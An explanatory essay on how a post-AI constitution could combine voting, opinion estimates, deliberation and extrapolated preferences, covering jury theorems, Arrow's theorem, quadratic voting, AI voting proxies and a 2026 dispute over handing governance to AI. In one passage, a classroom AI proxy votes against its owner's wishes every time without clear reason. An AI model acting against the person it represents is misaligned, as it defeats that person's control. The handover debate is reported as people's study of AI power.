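# Constitutional Checks and Balances for a Post-AI Society: Voting, Opinion Estimation, Deliberation and Extrapolated Preferences

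## What a post-AI constitution would have to decide

A constitution sets out who may govern a community, how they make decisions, and who can stop them. The people who drafted today's constitutions assumed that humans would do the governing, with legislators making the laws, civil servants and police officers carrying them out, and judges hearing complaints. In a post-AI society, which does not yet exist, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would do most of the economic and administrative work, including much of the work of the state. Its constitution would have to settle how the public instructs the systems that do government work, and how it can stop them or change their instructions.

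Housing benefit helps poor tenants pay their rent. At present a ministry's lawyers draft the rules, clerks assess the claims and investigators look for fraud. In a post-AI state, one system could draft the rules and estimate their cost, another could assess each claim within seconds, and a third could check claims against bank records and stop payments that break the rules. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) defines governing in the same way, as designing, implementing and enforcing the rules by which a community or institution operates. Somebody would still have to decide what the benefit is for. If a minister tells the system to spend the budget well, it has to rank the needs of a family with small children against those of a disabled man who lives alone, and it can't derive that ranking from data about rents.

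Lazar and Pascal expect the human share of such choices to shrink in stages as governments adopt artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match the median person at any cognitive task. If AGI does the tasks of government better than officials do, governments will have a strong reason to give it those tasks. They will then be tempted to let it choose which tasks to pursue, and later to let it set the society's priorities. This could happen without anyone seizing power. The direct evidence for this forecast is thin, but Lazar and Pascal draw on decades of research on automation, from which they conclude that people overseeing an automated task will fail at the critical moment.

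Elections might not be enough to stop people from losing influence over the state. Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. Once machines supply the force, the paperwork and the revenue, he argues, people could lose their influence even if voting continued. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) likewise separates explicit controls, such as voting, from implicit ones that arise because a state cannot function without human participation. The book *Liberty by Design* gives an example of an implicit control: an employee who might refuse to take part in an illegal act.

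### Five parts of a decision procedure

A procedure for instructing such a state can draw on five parts. A vote turns citizens' choices among fixed options into a decision that binds everyone, including those who chose otherwise. An opinion estimate uses answers from a sample of people, a statistical model of the population, or both to gauge how many people prefer each option. In a deliberation, a group of citizens receives evidence and time to argue, then reaches a group judgement, often as a list of recommendations. Extrapolation uses what people have said and done to predict what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Its most ambitious form is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want under such conditions, where those wants agree. A check acts on a decision that somebody else has made or is about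 to make, and can block it, delay it, open it to inspection, reverse it or let it stand.

A vote changes the law, while an opinion estimate with identical percentages only describes people until some rule gives it force. Checks restrain whoever acts on people's wishes, whereas the other parts supply those wishes. Checks also vary considerably in strength. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious items and publishes the results. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, offers it as an example of how automation could help citizens watch politicians. It is a weaker check because Rosie can expose a dubious claim but cannot refuse to pay it.

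### Three kinds of preference

A constitution would have to distinguish between people's expressed, considered and extrapolated preferences. An expressed preference is what a person says or votes for now. For example, a woman who drives to work might tell a pollster that she opposes her town's proposal to turn the parking spaces on her street into a bus lane. A considered preference is what a person favours after learning about an issue and discussing it. If she then spends two Saturdays with forty neighbours, going through the traffic counts, questioning the bus company and listening to a man whose eyesight keeps him from driving, she might come to favour a lane that operates only in the rush hour. An extrapolated preference is what a person would want under idealised conditions, for instance if she knew how the lane would affect every household over the next twenty years and had unlimited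 time and patience to reflect on it. She might then want the rush-hour lane, the full lane, or a scheme that nobody in the town has thought of.

A pollster can record a town resident's view before and after two Saturdays of discussion. If an AI system predicts what she will think afterwards, the town can hold the discussions and check. The town can't check a prediction of her extrapolated preference, meaning what she would think with unlimited knowledge, because no one ever has unlimited knowledge. Anyone who claims to know that preference is relying on a model of her and on an opinion about what counts as better thinking.

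Her change of mind depended on who prepared the traffic counts and who came to speak, so her considered preference is not necessarily truer than her first. If the organisers had invited four shopkeepers and no one from the bus company, she might well have gone home with her first opinion and held it more firmly.

### Legitimacy and error correction

Every procedure for deciding about the bus lane, or anything larger, faces two tests. One is legitimacy, the quality that gives people, including those who lose, good reason to accept a decision. Philosophers disagree about whether that reason comes from a fair procedure, consent, good results or something else. Surveys of legitimacy measure only whether people believe a decision has this quality, and people can believe that about the result of a rigged election.

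Error correction is the ability both to notice that a decision or procedure was mistaken and to reverse it. If a country's rulers cannot lose office, its free press will find mistakes that nobody can undo. A parliament that can repeal any law will still leave a bad one in place if no one has measured its effects. Lock-in is the usual term for a decision or distribution of power that can no longer be changed.

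A procedure can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the town's AI administration predicts, from years of travel and survey data, that 70 per cent of residents would favour the full bus lane once they had lived with it, and builds the lane over a weekend. A year later a survey finds 70 per cent in favour, as predicted. Yet nobody asked the residents beforehand, and no council authorised the system to act on its forecasts, so a shopkeeper who lost her customers' parking has been given no reason to accept the result. The system may be good at correcting its smaller errors, since it can compare each forecast with the next survey and adjust the lane within days. But the residents have no way to overrule it if it has been forecasting the wrong thing, such as the wishes of car owners on a street where half the people have no car.

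Now suppose that the town holds a referendum instead. Turnout is high, the count is honest, and 55 per cent vote against the lane, many of them because an official leaflet put the extra delay for drivers at twelve minutes when the engineers had calculated two. The losers had an equal say under a rule that the town adopted beforehand, which is a respectable reason to accept the outcome. Better forecasting would not have given the administration that authority. But the result was still a mistake by the voters' own standards, and a higher turnout would not have corrected the leaflet. To put the mistake right, the town needs things that the vote itself does not provide, such as a local reporter who finds the misprint and a rule that lets residents vote again before ten years have passed.

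### From "Franchise" to constitutions for AI

Isaac Asimov described a state of this kind in his 1955 short story "Franchise". Three years earlier, the American network CBS had used a computer, UNIVAC, to forecast a presidential election from early returns, and Asimov took the idea to its limit. In his United States of 2008, a computer named Multivac picks Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana, as the only voter of the year. Muller never names a candidate. Multivac questions him on subjects such as the price of eggs, combines his reactions with its existing data about the country, and calculates who would have won each office. An opinion estimate with a sample of one thus has the legal force of a vote. Muller ends the day proud of having exercised the franchise, but nobody can compare the result with an ordinary election because none is held.

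In the AI industry, the word "constitution" has acquired a second meaning. Anthropic uses it for a document that sets out the values and conduct it wants from its AI model, Claude. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) presents the spread of such language as a response to the growing power of AI systems and the firms that own them. Some writers on AI safety propose drafting a constitution for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before anyone has built it, because there may not be enough time to draft one between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligent AI. These documents describe how an AI should behave, but who may amend them is a constitutional question in the older sense.

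For now, companies answer that question themselves. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects that private firms are making decisions of constitutional consequence behind closed doors, on schedules that the public neither sets nor sees. Asking the public for its views does not remove the objection because, as Lazar and Pascal point out, whoever accepts "democratic inputs" already controls the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once brought together around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely replies that companies alone still decide whether and how to use such contributions, which makes the exercise closer to market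 research than to authorisation.

### The dispute of November 2026

Lovely was writing during a public dispute over "handover", the idea that humanity should pass control of its future to a superintelligent AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions, provided that the systems are aligned (they reliably act on the values intended for them), coherent and well tested, and that they keep revising their values through reflection. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most people would have consented to it. Ball addressed a more resigned view in a Harvard lecture that he published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*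 (2026), he told his audience that much of the industry expects AI to run companies and governing bodies because it thinks this is inevitable, whether or not it thinks it is good. He rejected that view but admitted that events could prove him wrong.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe to do so. By her account, they draw an analogy with self-driving cars. Once the statistics show that the machine prevents more deaths than a person would, they argue, refusing to let it drive becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical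 cases" over to AI, and as saying elsewhere that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources among humans, though *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that he acknowledged deep uncertainty. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

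Rival executives had meanwhile spoken up for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

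Amodei answered within hours. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said that Axios had confused AI that governs a society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, which he often favours. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to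 AI* (2026), noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover.

The episode is good evidence that the question has become public, but it doesn't reliably show how many people in the industry hold each view, because the employees are anonymous and the executives compete for the same customers. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they want people to remain in charge. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars but harder to apply to the housing-benefit office, where a system that handles every claim from beginning to end also decides all the doubtful ones, and so makes policy.

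Agreeing that people should decide also leaves open how they would do it. Amodei suggested in a February interview that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this now because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years". Lovely replied by asking him whether any country's public, in a citizens' assembly or a referendum, would choose to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Lovely believes that people would vote against building AGI at all if given the chance.

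## Voting and its limits

A government could learn almost as much about public opinion from a good poll, at a fraction of the cost, as from the referendum on recursive self-improvement that Lovely asked about. But a binding referendum would also authorise one course of action and rule out the other, giving judges, officials and any AI systems working under them an instruction to follow. Elections likewise give people the authority to hold office, or take it away.

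A vote also gives each person equal formal power. A pollster who reached too few young men may count each one's answer twice, but an election official who did this would be committing fraud. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four modest conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible pattern of votes, ignore who cast which vote, and treat the two options alike. In addition, a voter who switches to an option must never harm it and must break any tie in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for change does not treat the options alike, because the status quo wins by default.

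Other people can also check the result of a vote. Rival parties watch officials empty the boxes and can demand a recount, because the number of ballots for each option is a matter of fact. With a survey, two competent statisticians can weight the same responses differently and get different percentages, and recounting the responses wouldn't show which is right. An honest count can still record a mistake, as it did in the town with the misprinted leaflet.

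### Condorcet's jury theorem

Some defenders of democracy argue that majorities tend to be right. They rely mainly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half but less than 1. The voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no information about whether another is. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

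With three voters and p = 0.55, all three are right with probability 0.55³, about 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, about 0.408, so the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. For n voters, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With p still at 0.55, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with 1,001.

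The improvement comes from the law of large numbers. As the electorate grows, the share of correct votes clusters more tightly around 55 per cent. With 101 voters, its standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so the share falls below half fairly often. With 1,001 voters, the standard deviation is only 1.6 points. For the same reason, larger electorates do worse when each voter is slightly less accurate than a coin toss. At p = 0.45, a majority of 101 voters is right about 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

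The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a bus lane will delay drivers by two minutes or twelve. The question of whether drivers should accept a two-minute delay for the sake of the passengers may have no correct answer, and many political votes mix the two kinds of question. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds that advocates of rule by experts can use the theorem too. If 101 specialists are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is more likely to be right than the majority of 1,001 ordinary voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time. The case for giving everyone an equal vote therefore can't rest on accuracy alone.

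### Voters with the same adviser

Independence is the assumption most at risk in a society where people ask AI systems how to vote. A secret ballot keeps voters from copying one another in the booth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their errors can still have a common cause, such as evidence that misleads all of them. The town's misprinted leaflet was one such cause, and an AI adviser that millions of people consult could be a much larger one. Theorists have long studied the similar case of voters who follow an opinion leader. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), correlated errors can erode the advantage of a majority or even reverse it.

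Following an accurate AI adviser can make each follower more likely to vote correctly but the majority less reliable. If 1,001 people vote independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If 100 of them instead follow an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, that figure falls to about 87 per cent, because the followers usually change the result when the adviser is wrong. If 400 follow it, the majority is right almost exactly when the adviser is, 80 per cent of the time. In a very large electorate, the majority is almost always wrong when the adviser is wrong once more than one voter in eleven follows it, because 55 per cent of the other ten elevenths is exactly half of all voters.

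Shared advice can also help. If 1,001 people vote on a technical question and each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. If they all followed an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 80 per cent of the time too, but no more often than that.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general formula for how much correlated errors weaken a vote. If any two voters' errors have a correlation of γ, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always err together, the vote share of n voters is only as stable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. This number never exceeds 1/γ, however large n becomes. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is only about as stable as that of ten independent ones. For comparison, eleven independent voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time produce a correct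 majority only 63 per cent of the time.

Consulting several AI systems from different companies seems to help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test used 1,000 such items and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, their majority would have been correct about 94 per cent of the time. The actual majority was correct 72 per cent of the time, practically the same as the best single model. By the formula above, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent voters. The human annotators were worth 5.8, so people share errors too, though to a lesser degree.

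The models in Kohli's panel date from 2024 and 2025, and the task has little to do with politics. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 language models across four tasks, also reports that the models often make errors on the same cases.

A lopsided result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would disagree. If twenty advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999 per cent of cases, but at least two advisers take each side in about 61 per cent. If a real panel splits this way much less often, its members may be sharing their errors, or the question may be easy. A landslide in a referendum would call for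 the same caution if most of the voters had asked the same AI assistant.

### Cycles and strategic votes

Condorcet also found a difficulty that does not arise from error. Three residents rank three options for their street: a full bus lane, a rush-hour bus lane, and parking as it is now.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Full lane | Rush-hour lane | Parking |
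| Ben | Rush-hour lane | Parking | Full lane |
| Chloe | Parking | Full lane | Rush-hour lane |

Ana and Chloe prefer the full lane to the rush-hour lane. Ana and Ben prefer the rush-hour lane to parking, and Ben and Chloe prefer parking to the full lane. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent. If the council holds two votes in succession, whoever sets the order decides the outcome. A chair who wants to keep the parking spaces can hold the first vote between the two lanes and the second between the winner, the full lane, and parking.

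In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings have faults of their own. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, concerns any finite group of two or more people and more than two options. No rule for turning their individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
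- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

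Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except social ordering. The political scientist William Riker went too far when he concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, because majority voting still gives a consistent ordering for many patterns of preference. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if the options lie along one scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Hours of bus lane per day might be such a scale. Chloe's preferences don't fit this pattern, because she puts the halfway option last.

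Voters may also misstate their rankings. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that accept any combination of rankings and always pick exactly one winner. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one voter is a dictator who always gets her way, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. A rule that never rewards false rankings in this way is called strategy-proof.

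Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed a points system that is easy to exploit. With four options, a voter's first choice earns four points, her second three, and so on. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. But if the first voter dishonestly moves B to the bottom of her list, B falls to 9 points and her favourite, A, wins with 10. Borda reportedly told critics that he had designed the scheme for honest people.

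### What better knowledge of preferences would change

Schneier (2025), in *Reimagining Democracy*, asks whether a legislature would still make sense if an AI system could find policies that balanced every voter's preferences. A system that knew everyone's true ranking wouldn't need ballots, so nobody could cast a dishonest one, although people who knew it was watching them might act out preferences they didn't have. Ana, Ben and Chloe's true rankings would still produce a cycle, because the cycle doesn't come from ignorance or lies.

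Arrow wanted a rule that would work for any preferences people might have, because he imagined choosing it before anyone had asked them. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that a society needs a ranking only for the preferences its members actually hold, which Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out. But somebody would still have to decide which ranking to adopt. Serge Kolm, another economist, suggested that what a procedure would have done with different preferences matters when people try to justify it. Without a rule fixed in advance, Ben could not tell whether the system had applied a principle to break the tie or had simply favoured Ana.

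If the system could measure on a common scale how much each person gains from each option, that would help more than accurate rankings, because some rules would then satisfy suitably restated versions of Arrow's conditions. But these rules disagree with one another. Suppose the full lane gives the three residents gains of 9, 8 and 1, while the rush-hour lane gives each of them 5. A rule that maximises the total gain picks the full lane, by 18 to 15, while a rule that protects whoever gains least picks the rush-hour lane, by 5 to 1. Data about the residents can't settle which rule is fairer, and Arrow doubted that comparing one person's utility with another's had any meaning.

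### Votes on reasons and votes on conclusions

Majorities can contradict themselves even on yes-or-no questions. In an example that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. She is liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and she did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did she do it? | Is she liable? |
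|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, yet a majority accepts each of the two premises while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and draws the inference, but wins if it votes directly on the verdict. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

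An AI administration that took its instructions from the public could run into this dilemma often. One majority in the town might believe that a bus lane would speed up the buses, and another might believe that faster buses would justify losing the parking spaces, while most residents opposed the lane because they doubted one claim or the other. The administration would build the lane if it asked residents about the facts and values and deduced the policy, but not if it asked them about the lane itself. Accurate figures would support either decision, so a constitution would have to settle beforehand which kind of question has binding answers.

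### Intensity and quadratic voting

Majority rule gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate need. Ten drivers who would each lose a minute a day can outvote three people who can't get to work without the bus. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, total benefit is greatest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to her stake. But a town that weighted votes by what residents said their stakes were would give them all a reason to exaggerate.

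Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed in the 2010s, discourages exaggeration by charging more for each additional vote. Each voter has a budget of credits and can buy several votes on one question, but v votes cost v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and four cost 16. If the three bus passengers buy four votes each for the lane and the ten drivers buy one each against it, the lane wins by 12 votes to 10, although ten of the thirteen voters oppose it. The passengers spend 48 credits in total and the drivers spend 10.

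The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. A voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her, so someone who cares twice as much as her neighbour will buy roughly twice as many votes. This comes close to the weights Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend, provided a credit is worth the same to both people and both see the same chance of a vote changing the outcome.

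Collusion undermines quadratic voting, in which the price in credits is the square of the number of votes bought. A woman who buys four votes alone pays 16 credits, but if she buys one and three friends each cast one as a favour, the four votes cost only 4 credits. Voters can also gain by opening extra accounts. Three people with 16 credits each could cast 12 votes between them, or 24 if they spread their 48 credits over twelve accounts. Officials would therefore need proof that every account belonged to a different person, and even then they couldn't easily stop real people from trading favours.

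If people buy credits with money, the square root reduces the advantage of wealth but does not remove it, because someone who spends a hundred times as much as her neighbour still gets ten times as many votes. Giving everyone an equal budget of artificial credits avoids that problem but can disadvantage people who are affected by many decisions. If each person has 100 credits, a motorist who cares about a single question can cast ten votes on it, while a disabled tenant who divides her credits evenly among ten important questions can cast only three votes on each.

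### AI and the supply of ballot questions

Someone has to write a question before people can vote on it. In places that allow citizens' initiatives, members of the public can put a law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. The proponent of one recent Californian measure, on the oversight of certain AI companies, had 180 days to collect 546,651 signatures, or about 3,000 a day, according to the California Secretary of State. An average of nine initiatives per election cycle have qualified for the state's ballot since 2010, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

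In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent. Language models can draft the legal text, and campaign software can send volunteers to the homes of the people most likely to sign. Fake accounts can make a small campaign look like a mass movement until real people join it. Each voter might also receive a different argument for the same proposal, with pensioners hearing about pensions and young environmentalists hearing about the land. Altman regards initiatives as a safety valve for public discontent, but only where citizens debate them properly and unions, charities and community groups can answer a well-funded campaign. He fears that AI will weaken both conditions.

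The argument is plausible, but it rests on possible mechanisms and an imagined European referendum in 2029. Altman doesn't count the initiatives that AI has already helped onto a ballot. Governments rather than citizens called the hurried votes he cites in Hungary and Qatar, and he doesn't attribute either to AI. The barriers to citizens' initiatives may also fall at different speeds. A language model can draft a law in minutes, but half a million registered Californians still have to sign the petition to put it on the ballot. The number of proposals could therefore grow much faster than the number that reach voters.

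Altman's main procedural remedy is a compulsory cooling-off period, with moderated public debate, between an initiative's qualification and the vote. He also wants heavy penalties for anyone who uses AI to fake a popular movement, and labels on political content made by AI, though he concedes that some systems can already remove the hidden marks on which such labels depend. A delay would give a local reporter time to find the misprint in a leaflet, but it wouldn't shorten the ballot. If nine initiatives became ninety, few people could study them all, and Altman warns that AI summaries can leave voters feeling informed when they haven't grasped the trade-offs. Many voters would probably consult the same few AI assistants or let an AI proxy fill in their ballots.

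## Votes cast by AI on a citizen's behalf

An AI proxy is an AI system that a citizen authorises to vote or negotiate for her. It could complete a ballot of ninety questions in minutes. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed such software since at least 2005 but could do little to test it before language models improved. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places César Hidalgo's 2018 version, "augmented democracy", between electing representatives and voting directly on everything.

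### From interview to vote

Suppose that Ana, who wants the full bus lane, acquires a proxy. To learn her views, it might study her past votes, put imaginary proposals to her or interview her at length. The simplest designs store the results in a text file and give it to a language model with each new proposal. Engineers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on her past choices. This may make it more accurate on familiar subjects but less reliable on new ones, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which proposes giving small investors proxies for company votes.

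Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, tried the text-file method with a class of thirty undergraduates and reported the results with two colleagues in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, not knowing that their answers would later be used to test the agents they trained. The agents, which ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched their owners' votes 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. That isn't accurate enough for casting binding votes. Two agents got all ten right. One owner had asked her agent which questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his agent to argue with him, but two students are too few to show that either approach works.

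Once the proxy has read a proposal, it can estimate the probability that its owner would support it. Fulay, Demir and colleagues would let a fund either round each probability to a yes or a no, or add up the unrounded probabilities. Suppose a thousand proxies each estimate a 60 per cent chance that their owner supports the bus lane. Rounding gives a unanimous vote for the lane, while adding the probabilities gives 600 votes to 400. The second result is the better estimate of what the thousand owners want, but it relies on fractional votes that none of them cast.

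*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that votes on its own when a citizen's record makes her position clear and asks her questions when it doesn't. She decides how often it should check with her, depending on how many mistakes she will tolerate.

Finally, the proxy reports its vote and its reasons, and the owner can overrule it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where owners can already review and overrule their agents, though the agents write opinions and rank statements instead of voting on laws. After an interview, an agent can join new discussions without its owner. A weekly email shows her one recent contribution, the one another model rated most likely to misrepresent her, and she can edit or withdraw it. Of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through agents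 hosted on the platform, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote or may not have read it.

Habermolt can recalculate its result after every correction because no law depends on that result. In a binding vote, a citizen could overrule her AI proxy only if the rules left enough time between the proxy's report and the count.

### Advice, draft ballots and standing authority

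A citizen can give a proxy more or less power. It can recommend a vote and leave her to cast it. It can draft a ballot that counts only once she approves it, so she abstains if she ignores it. Or it can have standing authority, in which case its vote counts unless she intervenes. The revision figures from Habermolt suggest that many citizens would do nothing. A draft ballot offers little more protection than standing authority if the citizen approves ninety answers with one click.

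Hall's class also tried an extreme form of standing authority, in which owners could watch their agents but not stop them. Each agent had 100 tokens to trade for votes on three divisive shareholder proposals. One sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and used the tokens on the other two, as he wanted. Another voted against its owner's wishes every time and gave no clear reason. Many agents gave tokens to others that already agreed with them. The tokens were worthless and the class ran the exercise only once, so the behaviour may not be typical. But most of the agents had learned only their owners' positions, and a negotiator also needs to know how much each issue matters to the person it represents.

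### Three proposals

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an agent trained on her opinions, ethical intuitions and spending priorities. Together these agents would form a "democratic swarm" that reads and votes on every bill. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on particular questions. Lavi admits that the plan is almost paradoxical, because people in power would have to build a system that takes their power away.

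The plan also weakens the secret ballot. A report telling a citizen how her proxy voted would let her prove her vote to a vote buyer, or let a domineering husband check it. Lavi replies that people value political privacy less than they used to and need anonymity mainly against undemocratic regimes, but this doesn't address the pressure a voter may face from her husband.

The AI Frontiers excerpt begins with a more modest step, an assistant that recommends candidates and donations. Later, proxies might answer frequent consultations that offer many options instead of a yes-or-no choice, and eventually millions of them might debate and vote in a single legislature. The excerpt calls these later stages speculative. In an earlier experiment by Hall, AI agents told to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 in twelve sessions and passed almost nothing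 of substance.

Hall himself puts less weight on voting. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he uses "political superintelligence" to mean AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand politics and act on it. He wants AI to inform people, represent them faithfully and operate under rules that its makers can't change on their own. A personal agent might follow school board meetings, claim benefits its owner has overlooked, comment on draft regulations and suggest how to vote. Hall would test such agents first where mistakes would do little harm, such as in shareholder votes.

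### Delegating to people instead

Liquid democracy is another way to vote on every question without studying them all. Each person can vote on any question herself or give her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on. If Ben gives his vote to Ana, and Ana gives both votes to a traffic engineer, the engineer casts three.

In practice, letting voters delegate their votes can give a few people enormous power. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) describes a real system where such "super-voters" led people to question whether it was democratic, and where many users became inactive. In simulations in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), one person ended up with almost all the votes when voters could see who was popular and delegates could pass votes on to others.

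Delegating to experts can also make decisions worse. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) reports two experiments in which the experts were better informed, yet groups chose correctly most often when everybody voted. In the experiment where theory gave a precise optimal rate of delegation, people delegated two to three times as often as that. The result fits Condorcet's theorem, since each delegated vote leaves fewer independent judgements. However, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites theoretical work in which liquid democracy probably does no harm under realistic patterns of delegation.

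Even if every citizen has a separate AI proxy, one company could influence many votes. Each proxy holds only one vote and is supposed to follow its owner's views, whereas a person who receives votes in liquid democracy uses her own judgement. But if 40 per cent of proxies run on one company's model, and that model leans towards the bus lane, the company's influence could rival a super-voter's without appearing in any list of delegations.

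### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists use "delegate" for a representative who does what voters say they want, and "trustee" for one who judges what would be best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". A proxy's designer has to choose between these roles. A delegate would vote for Ana's full lane because she has said she wants it. A trustee might vote against it if the model calculated that the lane would ruin the shop where she works.

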